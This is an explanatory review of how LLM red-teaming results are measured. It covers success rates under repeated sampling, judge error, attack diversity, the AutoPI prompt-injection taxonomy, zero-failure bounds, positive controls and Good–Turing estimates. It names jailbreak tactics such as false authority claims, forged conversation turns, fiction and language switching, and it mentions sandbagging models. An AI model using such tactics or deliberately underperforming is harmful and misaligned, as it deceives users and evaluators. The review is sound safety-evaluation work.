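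Attempts are seldom equally likely to succeed, though. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts at each of 100 goals, with an average success rate of 2 percent per attempt. If that rate is the same for every goal, the attacker should reach about 87 of them. If two goals always succeed and the other 98 never do, the average is still 2 percent, but the attacker reaches only two. Putting an average rate into the simple formula therefore gives an upper limit on how many goals the attacker can expect to reach. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the variation between prompts with a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. If its two parameters are 0.1 and 4.9, the mean is again 2 percent, but the attacker reaches only about 27 of the 100 goals.

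Attempts may also not be independent. If a tester sends the same text 100 times to a model that always gives the same reply, the hundred attempts amount to one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) makes this point and adds that attempts can differ only through randomness in the attack or in the target and its defences. It also gives an exact formula for stored attempts. If *c* of *M* attempts at a goal succeeded, a random selection of *N* of the *M* attempts includes at least one success with probability 1 − C(*M* − *c*, *N*)/C(*M*, *N*), where C(*M*, *N*) is the number of ways to choose *N* items from *M*. With two successes among 100 attempts, a random ten include at least one about 19 percent of the time. Readers can work out the rate for any smaller number of attempts if a team publishes its counts for each goal, but not if it publishes only a percentage.

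### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research, argues that people often compare attack success rates that measure different things. This is like calling one medical treatment better than another because its two-year survival rate is higher than the other's three-year survival rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack achieves a goal, given a range of possible goals, a definition of success, and conditions such as the number of attempts. Two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which the researchers call conceptual coherence, and each rate measures its probability accurately, which is measurement validity. Larger samples and tighter confidence bounds cannot make up for a failure of either.

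One of their examples is a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported that a new jailbreaking method succeeded 89 percent of the time on a Llama 2 model, against 31 percent for an established method. For the new method, Huang's team generated 392 replies to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge to evaluate. For the established method, they generated one reply per request. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies about 98 percent of the time. The new method may still be better, but these two success rates are not enough to establish that.

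Chouldechova and colleagues then tested a smaller Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. They sampled 50 replies to each plain request, at a setting that makes replies more random, and counted the request as successful if any reply was judged successful. The success rate was 83 percent. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaking methods, the best had scored 88 percent on that model. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but anyone who claims that an elaborate attack works should first show that it succeeds more often than repeating a plain request.

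Even if two tests allow the same number of attempts, they may not meet the second requirement, because some of their requests may not be harmful. The earlier comparison included a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of its ten requests about political activities and clearly would not for two. They considered the other seven borderline. They also object to ranking risk areas by success rate, since the test for one area may be much harder than the test for another.

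The judge can also distort a comparison. Let α be the true attack success rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is then TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Suppose two models both truly fail half the time. On the first, the judge catches 76 percent of failures and wrongly flags 16 percent of acceptable replies, so the measured rate is 46 percent. On the second, it catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent, so the measured rate is 60 percent. The second model looks clearly worse, even though the judge is 80 percent accurate on both.

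In practice, the choice of judge seems to affect which model looks more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64 percent for Haiku and 36 percent for Sonnet.

Chouldechova and colleagues propose defining what a rate measures before collecting it, checking that the requests fit that definition, and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack method. Few published comparisons do all of this. A developer who runs the same attacks on two versions of a model, with the same number of attempts, at least avoids the worst error. None of this affects red teaming that aims only to show that a failure is possible.

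### Different words for the same trick

Even an accurate success rate can't show whether the successful attacks reveal many weaknesses or only one, so researchers also measure how much those attacks differ. They usually use a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) averages this similarity over all pairs of successful attacks on the same goal, and a lower average means more diversity.

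Among the attackers trained for that paper, the more successful ones also tended to succeed in more varied ways. *OpenRT* (2026), which compared many attack methods, found no dependable link between success and variety. One method succeeded 97.5 percent of the time against GPT-5.2 with a diversity score of only 0.174, while another that explored more widely succeeded 11 percent of the time.

Embeddings are convenient, but they mostly capture what a text is about. Suppose a shop tester claims to be the regional manager in 500 messages about sofas, lamps and bookcases, some formal and some full of slang. The embeddings will be widely spread, although every message uses the same trick and a single rule to ignore claims of rank would stop them all. Attackers can also inflate the score by changing case or adding irrelevant opening words. Damianakis and Psounis found that an embedding model did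 better when they instructed it to represent how an attack was built instead of what it asked for. Its groupings then agreed with their own classification about halfway between chance and a perfect match. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI had already tried to measure the diversity of attacks separately from the diversity of their style, with a score for each, in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024).

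Another way to measure coverage is to sort successful attacks into named kinds and count the kinds. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) counts combinations of a consequence, an injection method and a place where the attacker's text enters. It compares two ways of searching for prompt injections. A search that only followed up promising leads succeeded in 45.5 percent of its tests and found 24 distinct combinations. A search that kept looking for new ones succeeded in 40.0 percent and found 81. The narrower search had the higher success rate, even though it found less than a third as many combinations. The 81 combinations are probably not 81 separate faults, because one weakness that an attacker can reach through both email and a calendar counts twice.

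A count also doesn't show how evenly findings are spread across categories, so He and colleagues add two measures of balance. One is the Gini–Simpson index, the chance that two findings picked at random belong to different categories. If 90 of the shop's 100 successful attacks claim a manager's authority and 10 tell a sad story, the index is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. An even split would give 0.5. The other measure, Shannon entropy, is more sensitive to rare categories.

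*MT-JailBench* (2026) compared a method that draws on a prepared pool of strategies with one that keeps to a single strategy and varies the conversation at random. The two eventually performed about equally well. This is a good reason not to collect strategy names for their own sake. But two methods that perform equally well may exploit different weaknesses or the same one, and a developer would want to know which.

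### The case for reporting both numbers

In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) make the fullest case for publishing technique coverage alongside the success rate. AutoPI is an automated red teamer for prompt injection. It uses PIAtlas, the researchers' own taxonomy, which classifies injections by how the attacker constructs the text. The version used in the paper has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. In each test scenario, AutoPI writes an attack for every sub-technique in turn, uses a judge's diagnosis to rework those that fail, and stops at the first success.

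They ran AutoPI on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, against the open model Qwen3.6-35B. For comparison, they also ran AutoPI in a second mode, which only refines one strong ready-made attack, and several rival attackers. Two of the rivals, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill, train before they attack.

| Attacker | Classes (of 6) | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) | Scenarios broken |
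|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 6 | 31 | 78 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, one attack refined | 5 | 20 | 35 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 6 | 22 | 48 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 6 | 21 | 38 | 84.1% |

Climbing the Hill succeeded in nearly twice as many scenarios as the full sweep, but more than 99 percent of its successes included a claim of authority. Attackers trained to maximise success often narrow to one tactic in this way. A developer who saw only the 84.1 percent success rate would know that the model was weak and might conclude that false authority was the whole problem. The full sweep also succeeded with fiction and with switching languages, which none of the other methods did.

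Damianakis and Psounis argue that coverage matters because an attacker needs only one technique that works. If a test leaves out the technique a model is weakest against, the model will look safer than it is. They cite Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood an attacker free to choose any method in 60 percent of scenarios. When the testers restricted the attacker to one technique, forging conversation turns, the model withstood it in only 36 percent. The attacker with a free choice had evidently not made full use of that technique.

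AutoPI is scored on the same taxonomy of techniques that it follows, which could inflate its score. To address this, the researchers had a language model label every attacker's successes from the text alone, without knowing which attacker wrote them. They also compared equal numbers of successes, since more successes give more chances to show a new technique. With 98 successes each, the full sweep averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. On embedding diversity, which doesn't use the taxonomy, PIMiner equalled AutoPI with one embedding model and beat it with another. AutoPI led with both models once the researchers excluded scenarios that the ready-made attack could break.

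AutoPI's lead is real but smaller than 31 against 22 suggests. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much tougher target, the full sweep broke only 6 of 97 scenarios and showed nine techniques, too few to conclude much about the attackers. The researchers also hope that varied attacks will make better training material for defences, but they did not test this by training a defence on AutoPI's attacks. There is reason to report both numbers even if that hope proves wrong.

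### Does a full grid mean a complete test?

Wei and colleagues report "full category coverage" for their automated method. It found 47 vulnerabilities in the open model GPT-OSS-20B across all six of their categories, which include leaking data, misusing tools and deliberately underperforming. They had instructed the search to spread out. Without that instruction, it found 44 vulnerabilities in only two categories. They say the instruction prevents systematic blind spots.

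The method prevents blind spots among those six categories. They don't include racial bias or bad advice to someone in distress, so the method could score six out of six on a model with serious faults of either kind. A category also counts as covered after one success, however much remains undiscovered within it. The AutoPI results show that measured coverage depends heavily on how finely the list is divided. In the same run, the full sweep reached 100 percent of classes, the same as Climbing the Hill, but 91 percent of techniques and 59 percent of sub-techniques.

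Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that PIAtlas leaves out what the attacker wants, how they found the attack and how it reaches the model. Testers could therefore succeed with all 34 techniques in emails and never try a calendar invitation. The researchers call PIAtlas's coverage "a falsifiable hypothesis, not a closed guarantee". Their published rules for changing the scheme require a new class to work by a mechanism that no existing class covers, appear in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents, and call for a different kind of defence. They checked 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh class.

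That check is less reassuring than it sounds, because the taxonomy is hard to prove wrong. Its classes are broad (one covers anything that changes "the instruction itself"), and an attack that fits none of them may count as a matter of delivery, which the taxonomy excludes. Each class also requires three public sources, so a new kind of attack must become fairly well known before it is included, and the list will lag behind the most inventive attackers.

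Still, critics can find gaps in a written list that they could not find if the testers kept it in their heads. When Iyer and colleagues placed benchmarks on their grid, the whole row for disrupting a service was empty, and adding three more benchmarks did not fill it. Researchers had already published attacks of that kind, including one that made a model produce 46 times as many tokens at the operator's expense. The furniture shop's taxonomy has the same gap. Its four categories cover refunds, addresses, rudeness and wardrobes, but not a customer who runs up the shop's bill by keeping the assistant writing all night.

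## What finding nothing proves

If the shop's testers hold 520 independent conversations with the assistant and it behaves well in all of them, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.57 percent, or one failure in 174 conversations. To calculate this limit, let *p* be the chance that a single conversation produces a failure. The chance that all *n* conversations go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls as *p* rises. The usual convention is to report the value of *p* at which this chance has dropped to 5 percent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

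Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer when there are more than about 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut to fellow surgeons for reports that list no complications.

The 0.57 percent limit means that an assistant with a higher failure rate would pass all 520 trials less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the true rate is below 0.57 percent with 95 percent probability, since that would also depend on what one believed before the test. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 trials would pass about 59 percent of the time. If it then handled 100,000 similar conversations a month, it would fail in about 100 of them.

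Kaur calculated how the problem grows as failures become rarer.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 520 trials | Trials needed to cut that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

The figure of 520 comes from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. The largest of the eight collections Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is more than enough for a failure that occurs once in 100 trials but too few for one that occurs once in 1,000.

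The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent one prompt to one model at two temperature settings, which control how random the replies are. They saw no harmful replies at 0.7 and four at 1.0. The difference could partly be luck, but a team that tested only at 0.7 would have found no harmful replies and had no reason to expect the four at 1.0.

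### When 520 prompts are fewer than 520 trials

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but testers often write a few templates and fill them in many ways. Suppose the shop's 520 prompts come from 20 templates, each with 26 versions that mention different furniture. Suppose also that the assistant fails on 1 percent of such prompts on average. If the prompts were independent, the assistant would have a 0.5 percent chance of passing all 520. If all 26 versions of a template always succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to 20 trials, and the chance of passing every prompt would be 82 percent.

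Most collections lie in between. Statisticians use a correlation ρ to measure how alike the results within a group are, with 0 for independent results and 1 for identical ones. With *m* prompts per group, the effective sample size is *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). For the shop, a ρ of only 0.1 reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 149 independent ones.

Kaur warns that this standard correction is only approximate for estimating the probability of a clean result. In the shop example, the simple formula with 149 trials gives the faulty assistant a 22 percent chance of passing. A fuller model, in which the failure rate varies between templates according to a beta distribution, gives about 8 percent. Both are far above the 0.5 percent from a naive count.

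The shop would do better to write new templates than more versions of the same ones, which soon add little. Ten times as many prompts, 5,200 in all, would raise the effective sample size only from 149 to 193, and it could never exceed 200, because each template is worth at most 1/ρ independent trials. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found the same kind of ceiling when language models rated the same items repeatedly. On one benchmark, ten ratings of an item held as much information as one or two independent ratings.

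In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) found clusters of prompts with similar meanings in every popular benchmark they examined. For adversarial tests, they estimate that the usual methods can overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Their correction relies on embeddings, so it probably still overcounts prompts that use the same trick on different subjects.

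The effect can be much larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark, derives its questions from a set of rules, with about 45 questions per rule. Results within a rule were correlated at about 0.9, so 40 questions gave roughly as much information as one independent question. Accounting for this raised the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and three leading models that had seemed to differ became statistically indistinguishable. The benchmark tests maintenance knowledge rather than safety, but red teams also build large question sets from small ones. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of calculating margins of error for clustered questions and found that only a Bayesian model with the clusters built in was reliable across sample sizes.

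A clean result makes the correction harder. If every prompt passes, the results do not vary, so the team cannot estimate ρ from them. It has to use a value from an earlier version of the target or from a similar model that sometimes failed.

Reports should also specify what they count as a trial. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had scored five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but it counted failures by prompt. Readers can calculate that the failure rate per prompt is probably between 0.33 and 3.09 percent, but they don't have the data to calculate the rate per response, which matters more to someone using the model.

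### How far a clean result should change one's mind

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of medical treatments, advises readers of a study that reported no harm to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. The zero-failure limit accounts only for the number of trials, and Kaur's framework adds the thoroughness of the search.

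It compares two possibilities, that the target is unsafe and that it is acceptable. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one run of the test procedure elicits a failure from an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. The second need not be zero, because an acceptable model may fail occasionally and a judge may raise false alarms. An unsafe model passes one run with probability 1 − *q*₁ and an acceptable model with probability 1 − *q*₀. For *n* independent runs without a failure, the likelihood ratio is therefore

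((1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀))ⁿ.

After the test, the odds that the model is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

In Kaur's main example, *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, so one clean run has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Someone who began with even odds that the model was unsafe should now put the probability at 10 percent. A second clean run would reduce it to about 1.2 percent. Kaur also measures the evidence in bits. One bit halves the odds, so a clean run provides 3.17 bits.

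A fixed set of prompts usually distinguishes an unsafe model from an acceptable one much less sharply. If an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model on one in 2,000, 520 clean trials have a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50 percent to about 44 percent. Matching one run of the sharper procedure would take about 4,400 such prompts. Fixed prompts work much better when failures are more common. With failure rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent, 520 clean trials lower the probability from 50 percent to about 7 percent.

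How much evidence is enough depends on the consequences of being wrong. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, someone who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe should release it only if the likelihood ratio is at most 1/100. Three clean runs of the sharper procedure would meet that standard. If unsafe models fail on one prompt in 100 and acceptable ones fail half as often, 915 clean prompts would also meet it. If both kinds fail a hundred times less often, the number rises to 92,097.

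Kaur uses the framework to defend benchmarks against critics who think them nearly worthless, and points out that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and an acceptable model that fails half as often as an unsafe one, this happens once the unsafe model's failure rate exceeds about 0.13 percent. Above about 0.27 percent, though, both results are evidence that the model is acceptable. At a rate of 1 percent, for example, an unsafe model should fail about five times in 520 trials, so seeing only one failure favors the acceptable model. A reproducible failure also proves that the model can fail in that way, which no number of clean trials can rule out.

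### Counting a campaign as one trial

The values of 0.9 and 0.1 would suit a skilled red-teaming campaign better than a single prompt. If an expert sends a hundred messages, choosing each in light of the last reply, Kaur counts them all as one trial because they depend on one another. If the expert starts with a mistaken idea about where the target is weak, all hundred may share the mistake. A second trial needs a different person or random seed, with no knowledge of the first attempt. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework in their own favour by counting messages as trials.

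On this view, readers cannot apply the formula to the thousands of hours that outside organisations spent testing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They would first need to know how many separate campaigns those hours covered, and how often such a campaign finds a universal jailbreak in a model that has one.

A high success rate alone isn't enough either. If a procedure finds what it counts as a failure in 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of acceptable ones, five clean campaigns provide 2.92 bits, less than one clean campaign with the sharper procedure. An attack success rate measured on unsafe models gives only *q*₁, so it cannot distinguish the two procedures.

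### Why the tester needs testing

Nobody can measure *q*₁ on the target itself, because nobody yet knows whether the target is unsafe. Kaur's solution is a positive control, a model known to have the failure. Developers can make one by planting a flaw in a model. The team then runs its whole procedure on the control and records how often it finds the failure.

Suppose nine of ten campaigns find the flaw. The best estimate of *q*₁ is 0.9, but with so few campaigns, the exact 95 percent interval runs from about 0.55 to nearly 1. At the lower end, with *q*₀ still at 0.1, a clean campaign would only halve the odds that the target is unsafe instead of dividing them by nine. The flaw in the control may also be easier to find than a real one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform, gives this warning about the models built for the study and adds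 that ten are too few to estimate a detection rate. If the target recognises tests and the control does not, the measured *q*₁ will again be too high.

Estimating *q*₀ requires a model known to be acceptable, which is harder to find. A cautious team can use the highest plausible value of *q*₀, which can only make its clean result look weaker. Kaur writes that laboratories often build positive controls but almost never publish how often their procedures succeed on them. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

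### When a clean result carries no evidence

If *q*₁ equals *q*₀, the likelihood ratio is 1 for any *n*. A blind spot makes them equal. If the assistant's only serious fault is the one with gift cards, testers without gift cards are no more likely to see a failure than they would be with an acceptable assistant. Someone who started with even odds should still have even odds after a million clean conversations.

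The zero-failure limit would not reveal this. After a million trials without a failure, the limit would be three in a million, which is correct for conversations without gift cards.

A team can build a positive control, a system with a known fault planted in it, only for a fault that somebody has thought of. The control would reveal the gap in the testers' methods if it contained the fault those methods miss, because the testers would fail to find it. A control with a different fault, such as wrongly refunding card payments, would not help. If the testers caught that fault nine times out of ten, that detection rate would apply only to that fault.

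This limits what a clean result can prove, even if the procedure is excellent at finding most faults. Suppose *q*₁ is 0.9 for four-fifths of the ways the assistant might be unsafe, but the last fifth lies in a blind spot, where *q*₁ equals *q*₀, at 0.1. After *n* clean campaigns, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 × (1/9)ⁿ + 0.2, which is 0.29 after one campaign and about 0.20 after three. It never falls below 0.2, so someone who started from even odds could never reduce the probability that the assistant is unsafe below about 17 percent. Using 0.9 for every fault would give about 0.1 percent after three clean campaigns. The one-fifth is made up, and a real team has no obvious way to learn the true share.

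A milder version of the problem arises when the test rarely produces situations that are common in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests, HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 or 0.19, depending on the method, but only about 0.06 to the real messages. The real messages came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question.

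### What failures seen once reveal about failures not yet seen

When tests find failures, the results also give some information about the kinds they missed. In 1953, the mathematician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will belong to a class not seen before. The estimate is the number of classes observed exactly once, known as singletons, divided by the total number of observations. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that the method came out of Good's work with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking at Bletchley Park.

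Suppose the shop's testers have recorded 400 failures, and 12 kinds of failure occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure they record will be of a new kind is 12/400, or 3 percent.

This works because a failure that is the only one of its kind in the log would have been a new discovery if it had arrived last. That is true of 12 of the 400 failures, so new discoveries make up about 3 percent of failures at this stage of the testing.

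The algebra gives the same answer. If a kind of failure has probability *pᵢ*, the chance that it is missing from *n* observations and appears in the next one is *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. Summing this over all kinds gives the expected chance that the next observation is a new kind. The expected share of singletons is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is slightly larger because it has one less factor of (1 − *pᵢ*). On average, the estimate is too high by at most 1/*n*.

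A particular estimate can be much further off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution of classes. With 400 observations and 95 percent confidence, it places the true value only within about 26 percentage points of the estimate, which would allow the shop's 3 percent to be as high as 29 percent. Typical errors are far smaller.

The 3 percent is a share of failures, not of conversations or kinds of failure. If the 400 failures came from 20,000 conversations, with at most one in each, the chance that the next conversation reveals a new kind is 12/20,000, or 0.06 percent. To estimate the minimum number of unseen species, ecologists square the number seen once and divide by twice the number seen twice. With 12 kinds of failure seen once and, say, six seen twice, the shop should expect at least 144/12 = 12 more kinds, all presumably rare. Capture–recapture,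 a related approach, uses the overlap between two teams' findings. None of these estimates reflects how serious the missing failures are.

The estimate also depends on how finely the testers sort the failures. If they file all 400 under the four harms in the shop's taxonomy, there will probably be no singletons, and the estimate will be zero. If they treat every differently worded reply as a separate kind, the estimate will be 100 percent. A useful classification would group failures that one repair would fix, but the testers may not know which those are until they have tried the repair.

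### Böhme's fuzzers and the beta testers

When a test finds no failures, there are none to sort. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, solved this problem in software testing by sorting everything the program did. Engineers test software with fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and check for crashes. Böhme treated each input as an animal caught in a forest and the path it took through the program as its species. An input that crashed the program would count as a different species from one that took the same path safely, so the chance of finding a new species is an upper bound on the chance of finding a new crash.

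In his main example, a fuzzer called AFL tested a library that handles JPEG images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found no crashes, but 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. An engineer could use these estimates to decide when to stop testing.

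Dividing 3 by 63.6 million gives a far tighter limit, about 5 in 100 million, on the chance that the next input will crash the program. Böhme's estimate is useful for measuring how much unfamiliar behaviour the fuzzer is still finding. A program that keeps doing new things deserves more testing even if it has not yet crashed.

To do the same, red teams would have to sort all of the target's replies, including the harmless ones, and language models have no obvious equivalent of a program path to sort them by. Clusters of similar conversations might work, but the bound would hold only if the judge recognised every failure.

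Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same formula to defects found by people trying software before its release. In fuzzing, a bug counts as common if the fuzzer triggers it often, which may have little to do with how people use the program. With real users, a defect is common if many of them encounter it. The share of singletons then estimates how likely a user is to encounter a defect that testing missed, which is closer to what a company deciding on a release wants to know.

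The researchers' upper bound holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 observations, the estimate averaged 29.3 percent and the true value 27.7 percent, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53 percent of runs. With 100 observations, that share rose to 89 percent. Every observation in the simulation recorded a defect, so a company estimating the risk for all its users would also have to count those who encountered none.

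They tested the method only on simulated data because public lists of bugs are unsuitable. People usually report a bug only once, no matter how many users encounter it, so nearly every bug would look like a singleton. To use the method, companies would need to record each encounter automatically. Crashes leave such records, but the shop's assistant doesn't crash when it gives a customer the wrong return deadline, and the customer may never find out.

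### Limits of the sampling process

Böhme's figures hold only for inputs that AFL can generate from the files it started with. Some programs do nothing interesting until an input contains a particular identifying number. Böhme compares missing such inputs to surveying the world's rainforests but leaving out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else. Counting the species elsewhere would not reveal how many the survey had missed. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) similarly points out that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it cannot reach.

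Sampling real users would probably find the shop's gift-card fault, because some customers pay that way, but it would probably miss faults that take deliberate effort to trigger. A customer is very unlikely to type a jailbreak by accident, but an attacker who knows one can use it every time. For fuzzing, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the estimate only to an attacker whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. This is a serious restriction for AI systems, since attackers can wait for better tools after the test ends.

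Both uses also depend on detecting failures when they occur. In one study Böhme cites, experts shown two pictures of bumblebees judged correctly only 60 percent of the time whether the bees belonged to the same species. Fuzzers have a similar problem because they rely on other tools to recognise faults. If the shop's judge ignores refunds made as store credit, those refunds will not appear in the failure log at all, even as singletons.

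Another assumption is that the chance of meeting each class stays the same throughout the test. AFL violates this assumption because it keeps inputs that reach new code and generates variations on them. Böhme's early results suggested that this did little harm, although one of his forecasts missed a sudden rise of about 12 percentage points in the code that AFL had reached. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimates substantially understate the remaining risk for fuzzers that adapt, and that an engineer who trusts them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. They proposed new estimates to correct for this. Human red teamers adapt at least as much as fuzzers do, so a Good–Turing estimate from their log is probably too low as well.

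New classes that arrive together cause the opposite error, an overestimate of the remaining risk. If a single run of a program reaches 23 new pieces of code, counting each as a singleton gives an estimated probability of 23, which is impossible. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) instead count the runs that contain at least one singleton. In their tests on real software, the usual estimate would have made engineers waste seven times as much testing time before stopping. A red team should make the same correction if one long conversation produces several new kinds of failure.

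Repairs also change what users can encounter. If the shop's assistant crashed at every request for a refund, 400 reports of that crash would contain no singletons, and the estimate would be zero. Once the shop fixed the crash, customers would reach the refund tool for the first time and could encounter any faults in it. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas say that their estimate applies only to the software in its current state. A company would normally repair the known faults before release, so it would need new observations of the repaired version.

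Customers' queries can change too. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts how often rare failures will occur over far more queries than were tested, by extrapolating from how likely each test query is to elicit them. This assumes that the test queries are representative of future ones. If the shop tests its assistant on customers in June and begins selling gift cards in November, neither that forecast nor a Good–Turing estimate from June will account for the gift-card fault.

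## Experiments on testers' instructions, language and background

Any estimate from a failure log depends on what the testers typed, which depends on their instructions, the languages they use and what they know from their own lives. Researchers have tried varying all of these.

### Changing only the instructions

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found thirteen ways in which instructions differ, including length, examples, definitions of harm, payment, and the time allowed, which ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Instructions for people often prohibit certain actions, such as deleting data, while instructions for AI attackers tend to state that no legal or ethical limits apply. Testers in two exercises may look for the same harm in the same system with instructions that have almost nothing in common.

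The experiment used five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, AISI and the Korean university KAIST. A language model rewrote each set for nine assignments, producing 45 sets in total. The assignments covered physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy, each at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the vaguest version named only the domain, the next specified loss of life, and the most detailed added an example about making a particular poison.

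A small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, simulated the testers. It read each set, wrote 100 attacks and improved them with an established automatic method. The researchers ran each attack against five open models, for a total of 45 × 100 × 5 = 22,500 attempts. After discarding runs that malfunctioned, they had 20,812 replies. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The table gives the attack success rates.

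| Harm | Domain only | Narrower harm | With a specific example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

More detailed instructions made attacks on autonomy and physical safety less successful. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm triggers refusals in well-guarded models. On the most heavily guarded of the five models, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9 percent to about 5 percent once the instructions mentioned loss of life. But the more detailed versions sometimes also changed the subject. The narrower version of harm to autonomy was about copyright, which few testers would think of if asked to threaten a person's autonomy.

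Other features of the instructions also seemed to matter. Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 percent when they did not. The success rate was 15.1 percent when the instructions defined harm and 18.7 percent when they did not. Short and long instructions both had higher success rates than medium ones. However, the researchers did not assign these features, which were already part of the original documents. Only two of the five documents contain examples, so that comparison is between two documents and three others that differ from them in many ways.

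Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger, proprietary model writing the instructions and attacks. Success rates rose, and level of detail and length still mattered. The effects of examples and definitions were now statistically significant only when the researchers did not control for other differences between the five documents. They treat this as a technical problem of overlapping variables, but it also means that five documents are too few to show whether the examples themselves helped. When the proprietary model was the target, length had no detectable effect, although it had been the strongest predictor among the open models.

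The large number of attacks can also make the results look more precise than they are. Attacks written from the same instructions tend to resemble one another, and there were only 45 sets of instructions. The analysis allows for differences between documents, domains and targets, but not between individual sets, so differences of two or three percentage points may be less certain than the reported significance suggests.

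### How much is a factor of 1.24?

Feffer and colleagues estimate that changing the domain of harm changed an attack's odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model changed them by a factor of about 1.31. Odds are successes divided by failures, so if attacks succeed 17 percent of the time, multiplying the odds by 1.24 raises the rate to about 20 percent, and multiplying by 1.31 raises it to about 21 percent. Both factors describe a typical difference (one standard deviation from the average), so a particular pair of domains or models may differ by more or less. The researchers conclude that which harm testers look for matters nearly as much as which model they test.

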